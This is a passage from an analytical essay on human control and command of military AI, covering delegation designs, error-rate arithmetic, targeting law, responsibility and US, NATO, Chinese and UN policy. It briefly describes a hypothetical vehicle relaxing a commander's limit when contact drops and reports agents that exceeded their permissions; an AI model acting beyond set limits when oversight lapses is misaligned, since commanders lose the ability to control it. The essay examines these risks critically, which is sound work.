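*S(f) = W(f) × A(f).*

Suppose a program would by default give a strength of 10 to keeping the valley safe and 8 to chasing each new radar signal. If the commander multiplies these by weights of 1 and 0.25, the strengths become 10 and 2, so the program mostly sticks to its plan. In a fast missile battle, the commander could raise the weight on radar signals.

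The speed of a change, however, is a poor guide to its importance. A child walking into the target area is a sudden local event, and a weighting that damps quick reactions could damp the reaction that should stop the attack. SYNTHComm's fixed constraints would have to prevent this, because a weighting alone can't. The two essays describe a proposal and report no trial of it.

The later version can still count as human control under another name, since the CNAS conditions and the NATO researchers' account both allow people to exercise control in advance. But the person who sets the weights has to understand them. If the general can't predict what raising a weight from 0.25 to 0.5 would do in her valley, choosing that number gives her little control over the resulting behaviour.

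### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt also wants people to decide earlier, but in a signed document. She borrows the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders may likewise be unable to decide at the time when many systems act at once, when one acts too fast to follow, or when one acts so slowly that nobody stays attentive, as with a surveillance vessel crossing an ocean.

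An "advance control directive" would come out of a long planning process:

1. A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts gathers what it knows about its own forces, the enemy, the weather and the ground.
2. The team rehearses the mission in simulation. It slows fast systems down and speeds slow ones up, so that people can follow each decision, and can also feed in bad sensor data or broken communications.
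3. It turns its decisions into permitted actions, conditions that trigger them, and limits.
4. The commander signs the directive, and her superior learns its main decision points and accepts ultimate responsibility.
5. During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and acts within its terms. It records what it does and reports when it is back in contact.

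The document would also state where the system has proved reliable, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what to do with a damaged machine. It has to cover inaction as well. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat full of civilians should help them if doing so would reveal its position. If the commander has never considered the question, the vessel's software may determine what happens.

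Devitt argues that a commander's signature means little if staff gave the commander partial information to suit their own agenda, just as a patient's consent means little if doctors withheld important facts. She also warns against decisions that become a box-ticking ritual.

Devitt reports that medical care directives have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but that a wealth of evidence shows they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are thorough enough to cover every possibility. She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that a force can limit the machine to functions the force can plan for. That helps with narrow tasks, but changing circumstances are as much of a problem in war as in a hospital. Devitt herself notes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster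 for British forces at Goose Green in the Falklands.

A directive therefore needs a default for situations that nobody foresaw. A loitering munition could abort its mission and land. A gun that protects a ship has no such safe default, because the ship may be lost if the gun does not fire.

Devitt presents command as one way to understand meaningful human control, and her design clearly preserves it. The design resembles the missile-defence crew's decision to let their gun fire only within set limits for six hours, but it involves more preparation and a better record. She claims only that a justified autonomous weapon should have a directive explaining the justification, not that every autonomous weapon is acceptable.

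### Meaningful human command

Three years later, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) gave the phrase a different meaning in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want commanders to direct machines through mission command, as they direct human subordinates. Whether a machine is enough like a subordinate for this is partly a legal question, but a fictional case shows how the design would work.

An unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander decides to send the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. One is fast but exposed, another has some cover but possible obstacles, and the last is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander picks the partly covered route and prioritises concealment over speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above a set level. If leaving the route would add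 more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the order back and sets off.

Dry ground throws up dust, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey. The vehicle informs the commander but doesn't need permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it starts the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour when contact returns, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

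Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for an evacuation it probably is, because waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle gained authority because it lost contact. If an armed vehicle followed the same rule, an enemy could give it more freedom to act by jamming its radio. The commander could prevent this by stating what each limit means when nobody answers, for example that the vehicle may lengthen the journey by up to 10% but may never open fire. The commander should also specify whether a limit on delay applies to each delay or to their total. If the 7% came on top of the earlier slowdown, the total was 9–10%, about twice the limit.

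Hepworth and colleagues reject meaningful human control because they take it to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which an enemy can disrupt and which slows a system down. Many accounts of control are broader. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for instance, allow for control at a distance in time and space. By their standard, a person who chooses the route, sets the limits and requires reports is controlling the vehicle, so most of "command" also counts as control. The exception is the detour, where the vehicle relaxed a limit that a person had set. The story ends well because its writers gave the vehicle good judgement. A real force would have to test whether its vehicles had such judgement.

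### Authority that rises and falls

All these designs settle much of the machine's authority before it acts. Maathuis and Cools would let it change continuously. Under their scheme of adjustable autonomy with co-learning, the officer learns from the AI's explanations and the AI learns from the officer's corrections. In their simulated cyberattack, this formula sets the rate at which authority changes:

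*0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.*

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35. The formula gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority rises. Maathuis and Cools also say that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But with the same starting trust and shared awareness, authority would still rise slightly even if uncertainty jumped to 1, presumably the top of the scale, because the result would be 0.0175. For authority to start falling at an uncertainty of 0.6, the weight on uncertainty would have to be about 0.45 instead of 0.25. A force could more safely add a separate rule that cuts the AI's authority at a fixed level of uncertainty, however much the officer trusts it.

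Their model also takes authority away from the AI and slows the flow of tasks when the officer's workload passes a safety threshold. This makes sense in planning, where a staff can postpone work. In missile defence, however, the enemy controls the flow, and taking authority away from the software would give more work to an officer who is already overloaded.

The design keeps humans in control, with continuous oversight and the option to intervene. But the officer has to know at every moment what the AI is allowed to do. The crew of the USS John S. McCain lost track of who was steering after a single accidental transfer of control, and authority that rises and falls during an operation could be even harder to follow.

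### When delegation pays

A simple rule can help a commander decide when to delegate. She should let the machine decide if the expected cost of its errors is lower than the expected cost of human errors plus the cost of waiting for a human:

*machine error rate × loss < human error rate × loss + cost of delay.*

Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the human 3%, and each error causes 100 units of harm. The machine's errors then cause an average of 5 units of harm per decision, and the human's cause 3. Delegating to the machine is better only if waiting for the human would cause more than 2 units of harm per decision.

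That can easily happen in missile defence. Suppose waiting for a person raises the chance that a real missile hits the ship by 40 percentage points, and the harm from a hit is also 100. If one alarm in ten is real, waiting adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 to the expected harm per alarm, and the gun should fire automatically. If only one alarm in 50 is real, waiting adds 0.8, and a person should decide. This assumes that the two error rates stay the same. The same gun might therefore warrant more autonomy in a battle at sea than under a busy air route in a tense peace.

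For a planned strike, an extra hour of review may do little harm. If it creates a 1% chance that the target gets away, and losing the target counts as a loss of 20, the expected loss from the delay is 0.2. The commander should keep the decision. Even if the target is a truck that may move overnight, she can consider a ten-minute check instead of delegating the decision or reviewing it until morning. To decide, she can estimate how much the check would raise the risk of losing the truck and what errors it would catch.

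The human error rate also depends on how much time people get. If the commander allows only 20 seconds and human errors rise from 3% to 5%, the rule favours the machine whenever delay does any harm. Automation then looks justified because of time pressure that the commander created herself.

The rule leaves out the option of sharing the decision. If a reviewer catches 60% of the machine's mistakes and rejects none of its good recommendations, the error rate falls from 5% to 2%. Full delegation is then better only if the delay from review does more harm than the extra 3 percentage points of error. Given the results of earlier experiments, a force can't assume that a person and a machine together will outperform the better of the two working alone, so it would have to test the pair.

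It also assumes the error rates are known. Five mistakes in 100 tests give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3% for the true rate. At the low end, the machine is better than the human, so delegation is worthwhile even if delay does no harm. At the high end, delegation is worthwhile only if the harm from delay exceeds 8.3. The harm in the missile-defence example was 4, which lies between these two thresholds, so a commander with only 100 tests couldn't be sure whether to delegate. An enemy who finds a good decoy could also push the true error rate outside the confidence interval.

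Measuring all errors on a single scale hides differences between them. A commander who misses a radar may have time to try again, but nobody can undo a strike on a clinic, so it may be reasonable to accept more delay than the rule implies to keep the chance to correct a mistake. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives has the same average loss as a certain loss of 100, but few commanders would treat the two as equal. Some duties also can't be traded off against other losses, so an obligation to verify a target doesn't lapse just because verification takes more time or resources.

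### Faster planning and better plans

Balis and O'Neill report that a British brigade, the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade Combat Team, sped up parts of its planning tenfold. Their evidence is an interview with Brigadier Stefan Crossfield, then the Army's chief data officer. They give no comparison group or number of plans, and don't say whether the plans were as good as before.

The gain also applies only to parts of the process. If planning took ten hours and the automated parts made up half of that, a tenfold improvement would cut those five hours to 30 minutes and the total to 5.5 hours. Planning would be less than twice as fast overall, though the change may still be worth making.

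Counting plans can mislead in the same way. Suppose a staff writes one plan an hour and 90% of its plans are workable, while a program writes ten in a minute and 60% of those are workable. The program produces far more good plans, but somebody has to find the four bad ones. If checking a plan takes 15 minutes, checking all ten takes two and a half hours.

A fair trial would give the same problems to staffs with and without AI, and have judges score the plans without knowing which staff produced them. The judges would assess whether each plan would work, whether it broke the commander's limits, and whether it would harm civilians. The trial should also switch the software off halfway through, because an enemy might disable it. Claims of faster decisions need this kind of evidence, whether they come from the British brigade or from later trials such as the US Air Force's DASH experiments of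 2025.

Even less evidence supports the other designs. Devitt, Annett and Giordano, and Hepworth and colleagues describe how command could work, and Maathuis and Cools simulated it without any officers.

### Monitors, lost skill and scattered decisions

Balis and O'Neill expect people to merely monitor AI, but those people will still have to make the decisions that it can't, which will probably be the hardest ones. Suppose ten officers used to make 20 decisions each a day, or 200 in total. If AI now handles 99% of them, the officers are left with two a day, and each makes a decision only about once every five days. The officer who gets a hard one will be out of practice. Annett and Giordano's compulsory review points would help where there is time to review.

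The loss could extend beyond routine work. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry about losing what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop it by making their own judgements under uncertainty, and they get less practice if they routinely defer to AI. If they all use similar models, they also lose the variety of outlook that helps somebody notice a surprise or a deception. Commanders may also not realise that designers have built political and ethical choices into the software.

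Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that a decline is likely, but they don't measure one. A force could do so by giving officers the same problems to solve without software before and after a year of working with the software. Experience doesn't improve every kind of judgement, especially if officers seldom learn whether they were right. Simulation might even give a young officer more decisions in a week, with quick feedback, than a staff job used to give her in a month.

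Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that commanders write out their reasoning, that colleagues be assigned to challenge it, and that headquarters be able to work without AI. Balis and O'Neill want smaller headquarters to keep posts in which future commanders can learn. That conflicts with reducing staff, because the main benefit of such a post is an experienced general 15 years later, so it will look like waste today. A force can lose some skills, such as calculating fuel by hand, with little harm, but somebody must be able to plan an operation after the enemy has brought down the network.

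Dividing a decision into many small parts can also mean that no one person made it. Bode uses "distributed agency" to mean a capacity to decide and act that arises from people and machines working together and doesn't belong wholly to either. In a headquarters, many people and several connected systems interact at once. If the truck turns out to be a drilling rig, the analyst can say that the program found it, the general can say that her staff validated it, and the duty officer can say that he only checked for the village.

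Bode wants armed forces to map how large a role people and machines each have in a given function, and then to judge where a larger role for machines is acceptable. A larger role may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. She doesn't conclude that people should give up deciding.

In the truck case, a staff could name, for each of the five parts of the decision, someone who could have changed the result and knew enough to see why they might need to. The general meets this test for framing, and the duty officer meets it for stopping if four minutes were enough. For generating options, the staff would have to name someone who could see which vehicles the program had discarded and could add one back or take one off the list. If nobody could, an officer's name on the form wouldn't mean that a person had controlled that part of the decision.

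## Law, responsibility and official policy

The law of armed conflict imposes its duties on people. It does not forbid them to use a program to rank targets, but using one does not excuse an officer from those duties. If the truck in the valley turns out to be a drilling rig, investigators will ask what the general, her analysts and the duty officer knew, and what they could have done to find out more.

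### Duties before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law. The rules come down to three duties, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also lists:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A radar truck is a military objective, but a well-drilling rig normally isn't.
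- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive.

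Software can help a good deal with distinction, because whether a truck carries a radar is a question of fact. Proportionality is harder to assess. A program can estimate how many people are in the clinic 300 metres from the trees and how likely a warhead is to hurt them. It can't calculate whether that risk is excessive in relation to ten days of safe flights, because the two have no common unit. DiNapoli quotes a British air chief marshal, Brian Burridge, who thought that, under the law, the human at the end of the chain is expected to make this judgement. The UN human rights office has also raised concerns about whether machines can make such assessments. But the treaty doesn't specify when a person must make them. An officer can judge the likely harm before launching a loitering munition, but her judgement holds only while conditions in the valley stay as she expects.

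The duty to cancel an attack makes the interval between the last look at the target and the strike important. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands soon after that last look. A munition that circles for six hours out of radio contact could strike long after a family has camped beside the target. The longer the interval, the more operators depend on limits they set in advance, and the fewer places they can lawfully use the munition. The law of attack therefore requires that people have trustworthy information to verify a target and enough control to call off an attack.

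### When it is reasonable to rely on a program

Courts judge commanders on the information they had, or should have obtained, at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, though it convicted him of other crimes. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the tribunal accepted that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a more demanding test to attacks that cause excessive civilian harm. It considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

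A general who acts on a score of 0.87 without knowing what it means is hardly making reasonable use of it. She doesn't need to understand neural networks, but she needs more than an average error rate. Suppose the program marks 95% of radar trucks as radars, and also wrongly marks 2% of all other vehicles. The force uses it in two places:

| | Near the front | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Radar trucks among 1,000 vehicles | 100 | 5 |
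| Radar trucks that the program marks, on average | 95 | 4.75 |
| Other vehicles that it marks, on average | 18 | 19.9 |
| Share of marked vehicles that are radars | 84% | 19% |

The program is equally good in both places, but about four in five of the vehicles it marks in the valley are mislabeled. A strike there based on the label alone would be very hard to defend.

Suppose a drone crew looks more closely at each marked vehicle and confirms 90% of the real radars and 5% of the others. If the crew's mistakes are independent of the program's, about 81% of the vehicles they confirm in the valley would be radars. If the truck is parked, this check is probably feasible, so the law requires it. If the truck is about to reach a village, there may be no time to check, but its identity would still be in doubt.

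Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. Neither sets a percentage, and lawyers disagree about whether a more valuable target justifies acting on weaker evidence. Even without a fixed threshold, a commander who means to rely on the program should know at least:

- how often it marks civilian objects as military, separately from how often it misses radars
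- whether anyone has tested it in similar country and against decoys
- how common real radars are where she is using it
- how old its data are, and whether her other sources draw on the same data
- which checks it doesn't perform

Some of the staff involved in the Minab strike reportedly got the last of these wrong. If nobody can tell the general these things, she can still use the program to decide where to send a drone, but she can't reasonably treat its label as the verification.

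### Reviewing a weapon before its use

Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. To pass a review, a weapon mainly has to be trustworthy, because the lawyers need evidence of what it does.

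A loitering munition clearly needs a legal review. A ranking program isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, and experts disagree about whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. A state that decides it doesn't could give a program that influences thousands of strikes less legal scrutiny than a new grenade. Reviews also go out of date quickly, since lawyers who approved a program's March version may know little about the one released in June.

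Lawyers are under pressure to finish reviews faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that calls for legal review of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. This lighter review is sensible for a simple sensor, and the order applies only to defences against drones, but it would be a poor model for software that nominates targets.

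### Who can fairly take the blame

Critics of military AI often argue that it leaves nobody to blame for a wrongful death. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have known of the danger and could have prevented it.
2. People who rely on opaque AI often can't tell when it is wrong.
3. If it also works quickly, they can't stop it in time.
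4. So when it contributes to a wrongful attack, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an influential version of this argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers couldn't foresee what a weapon that learns would do, the commander couldn't control it, and nobody could punish the machine. In practice, institutions usually blame someone. They may blame the duty officer, who approved the strike with four minutes to decide and no way to see why the program had chosen the truck.

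The first premise is plausible, but "could have known" includes what a careful person would have found out. A commander who uses a program in towns when it was tested only in open country can't excuse herself by saying that its mistakes surprised her. She also doesn't need to have foreseen a particular mistake to be responsible for it. If she knows that a tenth of the program's recommendations are wrong, she has taken a known risk, much like someone who drives with brakes that fail one time in ten. In many cases, investigators can find who was responsible by looking at decisions made weeks before the strike.

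The responsibility gap is harder to close if everyone behaved reasonably. Suppose a force tests its program well, gives reviewers enough time, and reduces mistakes to 1% of approved targets. It then attacks 1,000 targets. The officer can be 99% confident that each target is right, but if the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. Whoever ordered the campaign could expect about ten wrong strikes without knowing which ones they would be.

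The law mostly examines attacks one at a time, so it might not find fault with any of them. Whoever chose the number and pace of the strikes bears the most responsibility. The same problem arises with human analysts, but AI makes more strikes possible. AI also makes error rates easier to measure, so commanders know more about the overall risk, even though the system's opacity means they know less about each case.

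Criminal law leaves wider gaps in responsibility than morality does. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a careless targeting mistake often isn't a war crime, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. This was true before AI. States are also responsible for what their forces do and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty, but that doesn't give any particular officer a reason to be careful. A force could address this by naming in advance who accepts the program's error rate, who sets the pace and who can withdraw the program. Investigators could then blame the duty officer only for what he could have noticed in four minutes.

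### Programs and human subordinates

Commanders have always answered for subordinates whose minds they can't inspect, and this gives the advocates of trust a good reply. A general trusts her analyst because of his training, his record and the discipline he works under. If that is enough to make her fairly answerable for relying on him, testing and monitoring might be enough to make her fairly answerable for relying on a program.

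The law treats human subordinates and machines differently. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore requires a crime by a subordinate. A program can't commit a crime, so a court would have to judge the commander for her own decision to use it. Hepworth and colleagues propose directing machines through mission command, but this wouldn't make a machine a subordinate in law.

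A subordinate can also understand the purpose of an order. A lieutenant whose job is to protect transport aircraft would see that a drilling rig is no threat to them, even if it matched the written description of a radar truck. This difference may shrink as chatbots get better at inferring what people want. But OpenAI has had trouble with agents that exceeded their permissions, which is a reason not to assume the difference has disappeared.

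Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, which protects civilians from a bad commander. Engineers can build a similar refusal into software, for example by blocking any attack on a site on the no-strike list, but such a block covers only what the engineers foresaw. A commander who wanted to remove the block might need only one technician to do it for every headquarters, whereas he would have to persuade or replace each soldier who refused.

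The clearest difference between a lieutenant and a program is that a court can imprison the lieutenant. A military can retrain or withdraw a program, which may prevent the next mistake, but the victims' families are left with nobody who has answered for the deaths. A lieutenant who disobeys an order takes some of the blame, but a program can't be blamed, so people must take all of it or it goes unassigned.

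The comparison still has some force, because it shows that people can be responsible for relying on something they can't see into. But commanders also keep much control over the people they trust. The general can question her analyst, order him to stop and remove him from his post. She needs similar powers over a program if she is to be responsible for it in the same way.

### The US directive and the systems it omits

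The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. US officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. An operator can exercise it by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon, so a loitering munition could comply.

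The Department of Defense directive also requires trustworthiness, including reliable performance under realistic conditions and appropriate care by everyone who authorises or operates the weapon. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the policy an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

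The directive doesn't cover decision support, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It applies to a munition but not to the program that ranks forty trucks as possible targets. An officer could therefore meet every requirement for the missile she fires while basing her choice of target on software that the directive doesn't cover.

Other rules cover part of this gap. The law of war applies whatever tools a staff uses, and DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form. In 2021 the Pentagon also sent out a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring and so demand both control and trustworthiness. They aren't binding in the way a department instruction is, and compliance has been uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines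 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It asked one official from each of ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions:

- six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations
- four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets
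- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment

Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are clearer. The Pentagon division that helps teach the tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026.

### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make the department an "AI-first" warfighting force. It treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than AI that imperfectly follows its users' intentions, and it calls for contracts that permit any lawful use. It relies mainly on existing law to set limits. Its emphasis on speed makes both human control and trustworthiness harder to maintain.

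In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, a chapter on the future expects a move from a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true because the official described present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, but only the official's statement amounts to a promise of control. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, mentions a warning against relying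 too heavily on AI's outputs without human control.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires all AI in the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", including the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It calls for both trustworthiness and control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A staff that can discover and correct mistakes only after a strike might claim that its system meets this definition. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable but doesn't specify how much time or information they must have.

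It also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised text appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to US policy. The Pentagon is already expanding its use of such weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

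### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but its maker, Anthropic, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut their ties with it. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

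The ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government, but it doesn't let the company decide how the military fights. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. A company may refuse to sell its AI for a particular use, and the Pentagon may then buy from another vendor.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that present models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. A developer may well know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Government lawyers told the court that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says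 Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They made this argument for the Pentagon, but it is also a reason to listen when a developer warns that its product is unfit for a task. Aircraft makers similarly set limits on speed and altitude without being seen as commanding an air force.

The Pentagon has a stronger case against a supplier's permanent veto. Voters can replace a government but not a company's management, and a supplier can't see the circumstances of an operation. A force also lacks control of its own systems if a supplier can switch them off during a battle. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, so that danger was absent here. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This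 requirement concerns the state's control over its suppliers and doesn't help an officer check a target.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain, NATO and China all ask for human control or judgement, but they apply it to different things.

| Position | Main requirement | Does it cover decision support? | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes | Both |
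| NATO's principles of 2021, revised in 2024 | Appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, reliability, and an ability to switch systems off | Yes | Both |
| China's UN paper of 2022 | A ban on a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with human control and reliability for the rest | No | Both |

The Australian Army's professional site The Cove compares the British and NATO wording with the American. The British phrase allows the amount of human involvement to vary, so a fuel forecast may need much less than a strike near a clinic. This flexibility is useful to planners, but an outsider can't tell from the phrase alone whether 20 seconds of review is enough. Much therefore depends on how strictly the ministry applies its testing and assurance policy, JSP 936. Britain's position may also be changing. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе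 военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, but gives no details.

NATO's principles bind its members politically, and each member decides how to carry them out. Allies could all endorse "appropriate" judgement and still disagree about whether to accept a target that another ally's program nominated.

China's proposed ban would forbid very little. Its paper describes an unacceptable weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons that few armies would want to build. A munition with an off switch would be allowed, even if nobody had time to use the switch.

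### Nuclear decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement concerns only human control, which is sensible because no force could learn a nuclear system's error rate from experience. But it isn't a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Petrov's false alarm came from the warning system, and a president who freely decides to act on a false warning could still start a war.

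A US rule from the same year went further. DiNapoli quotes a White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Because the rule covered "informing", it applied to at least some of the work that goes into a warning. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", which seems to include this rule. The rescission removes an explicit public commitment, but it doesn't show that the United States has changed its nuclear practice, because other policies may require the same thing.

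### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument over the next two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will draft the instrument and make recommendations on its legal status.

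About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the non-binding agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Human Rights Watch saw the agreement as putting off the problem, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

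Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to be ready to consider a process outside the convention. A treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the states that build the most advanced weapons, but it might still influence what allies accept and what companies are willing to sell.

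The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons is a way to require trustworthiness, and limiting where and how long a weapon may operate is a form of control. The ban on targeting people would apply no matter how trustworthy the weapon was or how closely someone controlled it.

The experts' mandate covers weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Even a strong treaty on those weapons could therefore not cover a program that ranks trucks as targets, as long as an officer approves each strike.
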